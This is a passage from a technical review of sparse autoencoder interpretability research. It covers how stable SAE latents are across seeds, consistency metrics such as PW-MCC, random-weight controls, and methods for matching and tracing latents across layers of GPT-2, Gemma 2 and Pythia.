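Stable latents tend to be active more often than unstable ones. In the GPT-2 experiment, the averages were 0.44% and 0.18% of tokens. Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern across nine seeds, although some latents that appeared in only one run were active more often than many of the shared ones.

Automatic descriptions suggest that stable and unstable latents also differ in content. Unstable latents mostly responded to the surface form of words, such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. Among latents with accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the shares were 4.1% and 32.0%. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the descriptions, it correctly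 sorted 88 of 100 latents into stable and unstable.

They measured how much each group contributes by setting latents to zero and checking how much worse the reconstruction became. Since unstable latents are less active, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which roughly equalised the total activation removed. Removing stable latents still worsened the reconstruction far more. The result was the same when they put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token predictions. So a latent that fails to match across models may be one of the many that matter little to the network's output.

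Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had better descriptions on average, but many latents found in only one SAE were also easy to interpret and had good descriptions. With nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls towards zero. This suggests that some latents would still have no match after a few more runs.

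Reappearance rates also allow a more informative comparison in the invented example. Suppose model A's dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 3,000 have a match after reseeding and 2,500 have a match in model B. If 2,100 of those 2,500 are among the 3,000 reproducible latents, then 70% of the reproducible latents have a match in model B, compared with about 6% of the other 7,000. The 83% ratio of 2,500 to 3,000 can't show this difference because it doesn't depend on whether the same latents matched both times.

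### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

A latent that fails to reappear may still reflect real structure. Several features may lie in a small subspace, and each run may learn different directions within it. The directions from one run may then have no close matches in the other, even though both sets cover the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by measuring the effective rank of the decoder directions in each group, which is roughly the number of dimensions they fill. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions, which measure how far the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes, then

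$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A set of directions that spreads equally along m axes has an effective rank of m. For equal numbers of latents, the unstable ones had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions, depending on the cutoff, and the stable ones had an effective rank of about 620.

The main axes of the unstable latents in one run captured the unstable latents in another run nearly as well as those in the original. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run also worked about as well in another. This suggests that unstable latents lie in partly the same region of activation space across runs, even though their individual directions differ.

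However, this region is large. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of the squared length of a typical vector in 768 dimensions, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. The result therefore locates the unstable latents only roughly. Comparisons of whole feature spaces between models have the same limitation, because a high score doesn't identify any matching pair of latents.

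A toy model shows that confining real features to a small shared subspace can be enough to make their latents unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, with eight active at a time. The directions of 80 features were spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single two-dimensional plane. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs and resembled the true features less, although the plane itself matched across runs much better than chance. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real language model has this cause.

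A conclusion about a network can sometimes hold even when the latents of retrained SAEs don't match. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes SAEs for small networks trained to solve physics equations. Retraining those SAEs gave a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across separately trained networks. This stability supports a claim about the overall pattern of effects, but not about any particular latent.

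### Building a dictionary from many runs

If some latents reappear in nearly every run, researchers can collect them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates (cosine similarity of 0.7 or more), and estimated how often each remaining direction reappears. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 directions that had the highest rates, then trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Pooling a modest number of SAEs was enough to get this result.

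The pooled dictionary also scored about as well as an ordinary one on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. Its score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while two scores that test the effect of removing selected latents fell slightly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated such evaluations on a single SAE to measure the noise in their scores. The improvement in the description score is larger than the noise he estimated, though his estimates come from a different SAE. He recommends against using the two removal scores, partly because they can get worse as an SAE trains.

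Even the pooled dictionary lost some stability during the brief training, as some of its latents moved towards directions that reappear less often. Since training rewards better reconstruction, this suggests the less stable directions carry some useful information. Pooling also takes several training runs, and the results don't show that a single run can be equally stable and accurate.

### Consistency as a standard

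Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that every SAE study should report how well its dictionary agrees with retrained copies. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. It is the average absolute cosine after the best one-to-one matching of decoder directions:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

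On layer 8 of Pythia-160M's residual stream, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80. Song and colleagues present this result as a reply to the view that SAE features are inherently inconsistent.

The 0.80 is the average absolute cosine between paired latents, not the share of latents with a close match. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, PW-MCC would be 0.69 and no latent would pass a threshold of 0.7. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.3, PW-MCC would be lower, at 0.65, but half the latents would pass. The score also counts opposite directions as a perfect match, which is questionable for SAEs whose latents can only take positive values. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions for opposing concepts. It also notes that activation values can differ between runs even when the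 decoder directions look stable. A baseline that uses only decoders can therefore be too optimistic.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If an SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly with exactly k active latents, and no two different combinations of k latents give the same activation, then enough suitable data determines the dictionary up to the order and scaling of its directions. For a dictionary of n latents, the theorem guarantees this with $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitable examples. That is 940,800 examples for 16 latents with three active, and a number with about 200 digits for 16,384 latents with 32 active. Fewer may work, since TopK SAEs nearly recovered the true dictionary from 50,000 examples in a synthetic test of the 16-latent case. But the theorem can't guarantee consistency for a real language model, because the number of examples is too large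 and reconstruction is imperfect.

Their other synthetic tests show why two runs can disagree even when both are accurate. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features on the same measure, but only 0.77 against each other. Each feature had several good candidates, and the runs learned different ones. With only 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Low agreement can therefore come from too many latents or too few, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

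On Pythia-160M, common latents were again the most reproducible. The average cosine was 0.514 for latents active on at most 2.4 tokens per million and 0.964 for those active on more than about 26,700 per million. Song and colleagues also had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.28, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12. This is further evidence that a threshold of 0.4 accepts too many false matches.

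Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The disagreement is unresolved, and the studies used different networks and measures. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave each SAE type its highest PW-MCC, and their ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active latents that lowered the average.

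Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration but argue that stronger claims need a measured level of stability. Critics could object that a dictionary can be useful without being reproducible, or that researchers should care more about circuits than about single latents. But Song and colleagues argue that a circuit built from latents that change between runs is hard to verify. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

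### Similar performance with different latents

Good reconstruction can't replace this check. Ghosh and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with their 500-million-token reference. At 25 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but the BatchTopK SAE shared only 16.9% of its latents with the reference under Paulo and Belrose's criterion. That share rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

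These comparisons are between SAEs trained on different amounts of data, so they are not reseed baselines. The SAEs may also have had the same starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were independent. The missing baseline is the match rate between two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds. If that rate were 35%, the 28.9% match rate would be close to the most we could expect, but if it were 80%, the smaller amount of data would explain most of the mismatch.

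### The random-network control

A latent can also look meaningful even though the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of latents from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted when those latents were active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The scores fell close to chance in a further control, where they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

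A network with random weights still responds consistently to the same word, and this can be enough for an SAE to find latents with accurate descriptions. An accurate description therefore doesn't show that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent, and found that the number grew in later layers of trained models but stayed at one or a few in random ones.

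Stability across seeds distinguishes a trained network from one with random weights, at least in GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds, though many descriptions still scored well. The text, the architecture and the SAE's training procedure are therefore not enough by themselves to produce the agreement seen in the trained network.

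Yet the control doesn't show that each stable latent represents something the network learned, because a trained network also carries information about which word it has just read. This matters most when a study matches latents across models by the inputs that activate them. Two untrained networks reading the same text could both have a latent for the word "the", and those latents would correlate strongly. Such a study therefore also needs the match rate between untrained copies of its networks, to show how many of its matches don't depend on training.

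## Matching separately trained dictionaries from one layer to the next

Neighbouring layers of one network should be the easiest to match, because they share the residual stream. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues tried this by comparing the weights of the SAEs, and Balcells and colleagues by comparing the tokens on which latents are active.

### Pairing latents by their decoder vectors

Balagansky and colleagues start from the assumption that neighbouring layers have roughly the same latents in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the reordering π that brings the paired decoder vectors as close together as possible:

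$$\min_\pi \sum_i \lVert d_i - d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $d_i$ belongs to latent i at one layer and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ to its partner at the next. Each term expands to

$$\lVert d_i \rVert^2 + \lVert d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 - 2\, d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Every latent appears exactly once, so the squared lengths add up to the same total for every π. Only the dot products matter, and the problem becomes

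$$\max_\pi \sum_i d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

This is a one-to-one assignment problem with dot products as scores, so a standard linear assignment solver can handle it. The method requires only the two sets of weights and no text.

The main experiments also compare encoder weights in the same way. In a test on layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2, using decoder weights alone worked about as well as using both, but using encoder weights alone did much worse.

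### Folding the thresholds into the weights

If all decoder vectors have length one, the dot products are cosines and say nothing about how strongly a latent activates. In the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, part of that information is in each latent's activation threshold $\theta_i$. Balagansky and colleagues noticed that Gemma 2's activation vectors get longer with depth and that the average threshold grows with them, while the decoder vectors keep about the same length. They therefore move each threshold into the weights, which they call parameter folding:

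$$\tilde e_i = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \tilde b_i = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \tilde d_i = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \tilde\theta_i = 1$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder vector and $b_i$ its encoder offset. Folding doesn't change the SAE's output. If the threshold is 4 and the encoder gives 6, the latent contributes $6 d_i$. After folding, the encoder gives 1.5, which exceeds the new threshold of 1, and the contribution is $1.5 \times 4 d_i$, again $6 d_i$. But the decoder vector now has length 4, the smallest contribution the latent can make when it is active.

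With unit-length decoder directions, folding makes a pair's score its cosine multiplied by both thresholds. Suppose latents A1 and B1 have threshold 3, and A2 and B2 have threshold 1. The cosines are 0.8 for A1 with B1, 0.7 for A2 with B2, and 0.9 for each of the crossed pairs, A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. Without folding, the crossed pairs have the higher total score, 1.8 against 1.5. With folding, their total is 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9 = 5.4, which is lower than the other two pairs' total of 9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7 = 7.9. Folding therefore favours partners with similar thresholds.

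Growth with depth alone can't explain this benefit. If every threshold at the next layer were 10% higher, every decoder score would rise by 10% and the best assignment would stay the same. The decoder matching changes only because thresholds vary among the latents of one layer. Folding also lengthens the decoder vectors and shortens the encoder vectors wherever thresholds are above 1. This gives the decoder more weight in the combined score, which may help too, since the encoder alone matches badly.

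### Tests on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues used one SAE of about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They followed 100 paths of matched latents over 16 layers and had GPT-4o mini compare the Neuronpedia descriptions along each path. It rated each of the roughly 1,600 pairs SAME, MAYBE or DIFFERENT. Folding improved the ratings, and pairs with more similar weights tended to get better ratings.

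When they extended the test to the other layers, they found almost no SAME verdicts in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. They also measured how often matched latents are active together, which doesn't depend on descriptions. That rate was low in the early layers too, but not near zero, so some of the early matches were probably real even though the descriptions disagreed.

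Balagansky and colleagues' main explanation is uneven sparsity. The SAEs for layers 0 to 5 average 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 active latents per token, while those for layers 6 to 24 average between 69 and 83. If 141 latents are active at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3, at least 82 latents at layer 2 have no active partner. When they chose SAEs with more even counts, the matched latents explained considerably more of the next layer's variance.

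Uneven sparsity is unlikely to be the only reason SAME verdicts were rare. They were still rare from layer 5 to layer 9, where the counts only range from 68 to 73. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to judge from a short description.

Another test used the matches to skip a layer. Each latent's activation value at one layer was assigned to its matched latent at the next, and the next layer's decoder rebuilt that layer's activation from these values. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's prediction loss only slightly.

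However, a simpler replacement without any matching did at least as well. It decodes the latents with their own layer's decoder and passes the result on as if it were the next layer's activation. SAE Match did worse than this in the early layers and about as well in the later ones. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, with SAEs of five different sparsities, SAE Match gave a higher loss than the simple replacement. A badly wrong assignment would presumably have raised the loss much more, so the test does show that matched latents have similar directions. But the low loss seems to come mostly from how little a single late layer changes the residual stream. The Gemma Scope SAEs also share a starting seed, which may have made the matching easier.

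### Chaining matches over many layers

To match distant layers, Balagansky and colleagues compose the permutations. If latent 12 at layer 10 matches latent 300 at layer 11, and that one matches latent 45 at layer 12, then latent 12 at layer 10 goes with latent 45 at layer 12. In matrix form,

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)}\, P^{(A \to B)}$$

For 26 layers, 25 matchings between neighbours can be chained to connect all 325 pairs of layers. In principle, chaining can also follow a latent through drift, the gradual change of direction that crosscoders reveal. If a direction turns by 20 degrees in the same plane at each layer, its cosine from one layer to the next is 0.94, but after five layers its cosine with the original direction is −0.17, so direct matching would miss the connection.

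The cost is that errors accumulate. If each step is right for 95% of latents and errors are independent, the share still on the right path after 16 steps is

$$0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$$

Keeping 90% of latents on the right path over the same distance would take about 99.3% accuracy per step if errors were independent, but they probably aren't. If the same 5% of latents failed at every layer, the other 95% would stay on the right path throughout. One-to-one matching also causes errors because it never lets a path end. When a feature disappears from the residual stream, its latent still gets a partner at the next layer, and the path continues from there.

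Balagansky and colleagues compared composed and direct matches, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20. Composed matches were comparable to direct ones for nearby layers but worse for more distant layers. Similarity declined gradually with distance but remained noticeable for about five layers. They scored the verdicts from 1 to 3 and averaged them, so an average of 2 could mean that every pair was a MAYBE or that half were SAME and half DIFFERENT.

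### Latents that continue, disappear or combine

Because SAE Match gives every latent a partner, it can't show how many latents actually continue into the next layer. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) allow a latent to have no partner. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, using an SAE with 24,576 latents for each of its 12 layers, and compared every latent with every latent at the next layer on four measures.

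| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | how closely the two activation values rise and fall together |
| Jaccard similarity | tokens on which both latents are active, divided by tokens on which at least one is |
| Sufficiency | how often the later latent is active when the earlier one is |
| Necessity | how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is |

For all the measures except correlation, a latent counts as active when it reaches at least 20% of its maximum value.

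A latent "passes through" if its correlation with some latent at the next layer is at least 0.95. One latent for the word "panic" passes through from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But by this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers.

This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Gemma 2, where the later layers matched best. The models, SAEs and measures all differ. Correlation favours latents that respond to single tokens, as Wang and colleagues found, and *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) reports that latents in early layers often track simple properties such as a word's first letters. The more complex latents of later layers are therefore less likely to reach a correlation of 0.95, even if they continue into the next layer.

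The threshold itself is partly a matter of judgement. An experimenter looked at pairs of GPT-3.5 descriptions, decided whether they seemed equivalent, and adjusted the cutoff until it settled near 0.95. A result by Suvorikova and colleagues helps to show how strict that is. Suppose a latent's work is divided at the next layer, so that one new latent takes over on some tokens and another on the rest, with the same activation values as before. The similarity between the old latent and a new one is then

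$$\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

where m is the old latent's mean squared activation and $m_i$ is the part that the new latent takes over. They derive this for a version of correlation that doesn't subtract the means, which makes little difference for rare latents. An even division gives 0.71 for each half. Even a latent that keeps 90% of its mean squared activation scores only 0.949, and Balcells and colleagues would count it as disappearing.

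A latent can also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE fails to represent a feature that is still there. To test this, Balcells and colleagues looked for the old latent's direction in the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE fails to reconstruct. They found no sign of the missing latents there and suggest that these had split or merged. But the test would miss a feature whose direction had changed. These SAEs also have no reseed baseline, so some of the disappearances may come from the randomness of SAE training.

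Some latents at one layer seem to combine two from the layer before. A latent for Estonia at layer 2 has two earlier counterparts with a necessity of at least 0.999. One responds to places in the Baltic region and the other to place names, especially Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to a logical AND. A latent for the word "Life" is active whenever either of two narrower ones is, which resembles an OR. Each example shows only half of the logical relation, though. High necessity means that both earlier latents are active whenever the Estonia latent is, but the two could also be active together without it.

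Other latents seem to form gradually by becoming more specific. Layer 2 has a latent for "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and by layer 4 there is one mainly for evidence in court. Balcells and colleagues give examples of both patterns but don't estimate how common they are.

Matching latents by their decoder vectors may find where a latent continues in the next layer, but it often misses the combination of latents that produces it. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) studies triples of latents in Pythia-160M, in which a residual-stream latent at layer 7 and an MLP latent at layer 8 together predict a residual-stream latent after layer 8. In 38,125 of these triples, removing the MLP latent changed the target latent by at least two of the target's standard deviations. In 88% of those, neither source's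 decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target's. The share was 54% in a partial test on Gemma 3 4B.

### Comparing distant layers in one layer's space

In May 2026 Cao and colleagues proposed semantic optimal transport, which matches latents in distant layers by the transport distance between their most activating tokens instead of by their decoder vectors. To find the layer-5 counterpart of a layer-11 latent, they take 500 of each latent's most activating tokens and represent every token by its layer-11 activation, even the tokens for layer-5 latents. Each latent is then a weighted cloud of points in layer 11's activation space.

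Computing the transport cost for every pair of clouds would take too long, so the method first averages each cloud into a single point and keeps the 25 layer-5 latents whose averages are closest to that of the latent being matched. It then computes the full cost for only these 25 and picks the latent with the lowest. Multiplying all of a latent's activation values by the same number doesn't change its cloud, so the method doesn't need folding.

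They compared it with SAE Match and with the nearest-cosine rule from *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. The table shows the percentage of 100 sampled latents whose match gpt-oss-120b rated "similar".

| Model and layers | Semantic transport | Nearest cosine | SAE Match | Nearest cosine, composed | SAE Match, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | – | – |
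| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

On GPT-2, composing matches layer by layer did much worse than direct matching, roughly as accumulating errors would predict. If nearest-cosine matching were right 66.2% of the time at each of the six steps from layer 5 to layer 11, 8.4% of the paths would be right at every step, and the observed figure is 7.8%. For SAE Match, the same calculation gives 3.0%, and the observed figure is 6.8%.

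Semantic transport has a large advantage on Gemma 2, but those SAEs reconstruct the outputs of MLP blocks rather than the residual stream. An MLP output is only what one block adds to the stream, so there is less reason to expect the same directions at the next layer. This puts methods based on decoder vectors at a disadvantage, so the low SAE Match scores don't contradict Balagansky and colleagues' results. On GPT-2, where the SAEs do reconstruct the residual stream, the advantage is small. Between layers 5 and 11, it is one percentage point over SAE Match.

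The common space seems to matter more than the transport calculation. Cao and colleagues also tried a version that averages each cloud into a single point and picks the closest. It scored slightly lower than the full method on neighbouring layers, but higher between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma 2 (39.6% against 33.6%) and between layers 0 and 11 of GPT-2 (19.6% against 17.2%).

### How far to trust a language model's verdicts

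Some of these differences are within the noise of the evaluation. When Cao and colleagues ran their method again with the same settings, its score rose from 68.2% to 72.2% on neighbouring GPT-2 layers and from 33.6% to 37.6% between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma 2. Their confidence intervals include the variation from judging the same 100 latents repeatedly, but not the variation from the choice of latents. With a sample of 100, a score near 23% has a standard error of about four percentage points. All the methods were tested on the same sample, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than the individual scores.

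The judge may also favour semantic transport, because it reads captions written from the tokens that activate each latent, and semantic transport chooses its matches using much the same tokens. SAE Match and the nearest-cosine rule use only the decoder vectors, sometimes with a measure of scale. This test gives them no credit for matching a latent that keeps its direction but responds to somewhat different text, though another test would.

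Wrong descriptions can also distort the results, especially in tests that rely on an existing catalogue. Balcells and colleagues found a latent that GPT-3.5 had described as words for a geographical location, although it responds to the string "ria". Its correlation with a latent at the next layer, correctly described as the term "ria", is 0.992. A judge that saw only the two descriptions would probably call them different. Errors like this could make matching look worse than it is, while vague descriptions that fit many latents could make it look better. Neither set of tests includes the judge's verdicts on randomly chosen pairs, which would show how often it finds a similarity by chance. The lowest score in the table suggests that this chance rate is at most around 4% for Cao and colleagues' judge.

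Human judges can check some matches against known behaviour. Cao and colleagues had ten volunteers compare matches for 100 latents that respond to sums of two digits, using plots of each latent's activation on every sum. The volunteers preferred the matches from semantic transport by a wide margin. This is evidence that the method can tell similar latents apart, but all of the latents came from a single layer, so the experiment did not test the method's accuracy across layers.

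## Tracing where a feature comes from and testing the trace by intervention

Matching neighbouring layers shows which latents seem to continue, but not where the others come from. Between one layer's output and the next, only the attention block and the MLP block write to the residual stream, so a new feature must come from one or both of them. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues searched both blocks for the predecessors of each latent, then removed them to see whether the latent disappeared too.

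### The flow graph

The previous layer's output, the attention output and the MLP output can each have their own SAE. The method takes one latent at the layer's output, with decoder direction d, and finds its highest cosine with any latent in each of these three dictionaries:

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \cos\big(d, d_k^{(P)}\big), \qquad P \in \{R, A, M\}$$

R stands for the previous layer's residual stream, A for the attention output and M for the MLP output. Latents are matched to their nearest neighbours, so several can share a predecessor. The three scores together suggest one of four origins.

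| Residual score | Attention and MLP scores | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | both low | carried over from the previous layer |
| high | at least one high | processed: already present, then changed by a block |
| low | at least one high | newborn: created by a block |
| low | both low | unexplained |

The cutoffs for "high" and "low" differ from layer to layer. The method also requires all the SAEs to work in the same space. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs use 2,048-dimensional vectors from an earlier point in the attention block, while Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own attention SAEs and used Gemma Scope for the rest.

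To trace the feature further back, they repeat the search from the best match in the previous residual stream, one layer at a time. This produces a flow graph, which is a chain of residual-stream latents with attention and MLP latents attached wherever their scores are high enough.

### A particle-physics latent traced back to layer 0

One of their graphs starts from latent 14548 in the layer 24 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia describes this latent as terms for particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles. The table shows some of the graph's steps.

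| Layer | Description of the residual-stream latent | Residual score | MLP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | particle physics and Standard Model parameters | | |
| 17 | gauge bosons and their interactions | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 16 | terms and metrics from particle-physics experiments | | |
| 7 | technical terms for particle-physics measurements | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 6 | dark matter detection and experimental setups | | |
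| 5 | mathematical notation or scientific data | | |
| 0 | neglect or care in family relationships | | |

Every description on the main chain from layer 7 to layer 24 is about fundamental physics. The best MLP match at layer 17 is a latent for gauge theories, and after that layer the descriptions shift from measurements towards theory. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLP block added this theoretical content to a feature that was already there, so they count the layer-17 latent as processed.

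They also count the layer-7 latent as processed, but its residual score is only 0.30, so it fits the newborn case at least as well. If it is newborn, the earlier part of the chain isn't this feature's history. The method would still produce that part, because every latent has a nearest neighbour, even when the match is poor. The layer-0 latent for family relationships is probably one of these poor matches.

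A cutoff can end the chain earlier, but choosing one is difficult. In one steering experiment, Laptev and colleagues cut chains where the residual score fell below 0.5. That rule would end this chain at layer 17, even though the latents at layers 16 and 17 both respond to particle physics. A cutoff of 0.4 would keep that link and remove the doubtful one at layer 7.

### Do predecessors activate on the same tokens?

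If the scores show where a latent comes from, the latent and its predecessor should often be active together. Laptev and colleagues checked this on web pages, short stories, mathematical texts and Python code. They took 250 samples from each source and five random tokens from each sample, for a total of 5,000 tokens. For every latent active on a token, they recorded which of its three matches were also active. This gives seven combinations, such as "From MLP" or "From RES & MLP", and an eighth group, "From nowhere", for latents with no active match.

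The groups differed in their cosine scores roughly as expected. For example, the "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" groups differ only in whether the attention match is active. Across datasets and layers, the two groups' attention scores differed significantly in 100% of the tests, compared with 67% for the residual scores and 72% for the MLP scores. Cosine scores therefore provide some information about which predecessors are active.

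The mix of groups differs across three zones of Gemma 2 2B. In layers 0 to 5, "From nowhere" and "From RES" are prominent and the proportions fluctuate. In layers 6 to 15, the proportions are fairly stable. In layers 16 to 25, more latents come from the previous residual stream, and "From MLP" rises briefly around layer 18 and then declines. Laptev and colleagues take this to mean that later layers create fewer new features. Balagansky and colleagues also found better matches in Gemma 2's later layers, but this isn't independent confirmation because they used decoder directions from the same SAE collection.

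"From nowhere" was the largest group overall. Some of these latents may activate sporadically, and others may have been matched to the wrong predecessor. Groups involving attention were rare, and Laptev and colleagues think their own attention SAEs may be the reason. When they repeated the test with Llama Scope, attention was much more common, but they again found three zones and a rise in "From RES" towards the end. Gemma Scope's shared starting seed may also have favoured residual and MLP matches in Gemma 2.

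A latent's apparent origin can also change with the text. A latent in the "From ATT" group on one token had a 0.45 probability of being in "From RES & ATT" elsewhere. A flow graph built from weights gives each latent only one set of scores, so it can't show this variation.

### Removing the predecessors

Latents can be active on the same tokens without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, Laptev and colleagues subtracted a predecessor from the vector h in which it was found:

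$$h' = h - z_s\, d_s$$

Here $z_s$ is the predecessor's activation value and $d_s$ its decoder direction. They let the rest of the layer run and checked whether the target latent was still active. The experiment covered 13,106 active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18, on tokens from 35 web texts. Besides the success rate, they measured how much of the target's activation was lost:

$$1 - \frac{z_t^{\text{new}}}{z_t^{\text{old}}}$$

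This is 1 if the target switches off and 0 if nothing changes.

Removing the closest match switched off the target latent much more often than removing a random choice from the five closest. When the target had several active predecessors, removing just one had less effect, and switching the target off usually required removing them all. Even with every matched predecessor removed, the target in many of the groups was about as likely to stay active as to switch off, so the method was missing some causes.

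The advantage of the closest match is partly a matter of geometry. A latent's encoder vector $e_t$ determines when it is active, so subtracting the predecessor directly changes the target's raw encoder output by

$$-z_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s)$$

Suppose the target's encoder vector is the same as its unit-length decoder direction, its threshold is 4 and its raw output is 6. Removing a predecessor with activation value 6 and cosine 0.9 lowers the raw output by 5.4, to 0.6, and the target switches off. If the cosine is 0.3 instead, the raw output falls by only 1.8, to 4.2, and the target stays on. So removing a closer match will tend to switch the target off more often, even if the layer's attention and MLP blocks do nothing with that match.

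That is no problem for a feature that the residual stream carries forward, because persistence means that the same vector stays in the stream, but it is weaker evidence about computation. The success rate also measures only the target, so a removal that disturbed many other latents could still count as a success. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a stricter measure for synthetic data with known features. The measure divides the drop in the intended feature by the average change in all the others, so a ratio near 1 means the removal affected the intended feature about as much as the rest.

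Decoder cosine is a good substitute for $e_t \cdot d_s$ only if the target's encoder and decoder vectors are similar. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that the two vectors are closely aligned in the Gemma 2 SAEs. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the encoder vectors of latents in early layers often pick out recognisable groups of input tokens, while their decoder vectors rarely promote recognisable output tokens. The reverse is true in late layers. Two latents that write in the same direction may therefore respond to different inputs.

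Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs for steering, which changes a model's output by strengthening or weakening chosen latents. Weakening related latents across several layers suppressed a scientific topic better than weakening only the starting latents. Strengthening latents across layers usually made a topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

### Causes that point in a different direction

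An MLP block can turn one feature into another with a completely different direction, and decoder cosine similarity would probably miss the connection. Droste and colleagues studied triples meant to capture such cases. Each triple links a state latent, in the residual stream before the layer, and an update latent, in the layer's MLP output, to a target latent in the residual stream after the layer. They call the full list a transition atlas, and built it for layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M from 20 million tokens, using SAEs of about 33,000 latents.

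They first encoded layer 8's output with and without the MLP's contribution to measure how much the MLP changed each target. Then they ranked the triples on each token by the product of the state activation, the update activation and the absolute value of this change. They kept only the highest-ranked triples on each token, which left about 199 million, and further filters, including a minimum number of joint activations, reduced these to 262,735.

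Droste and colleagues scored each triple by how much the state and update latents predict together beyond what they predict separately:

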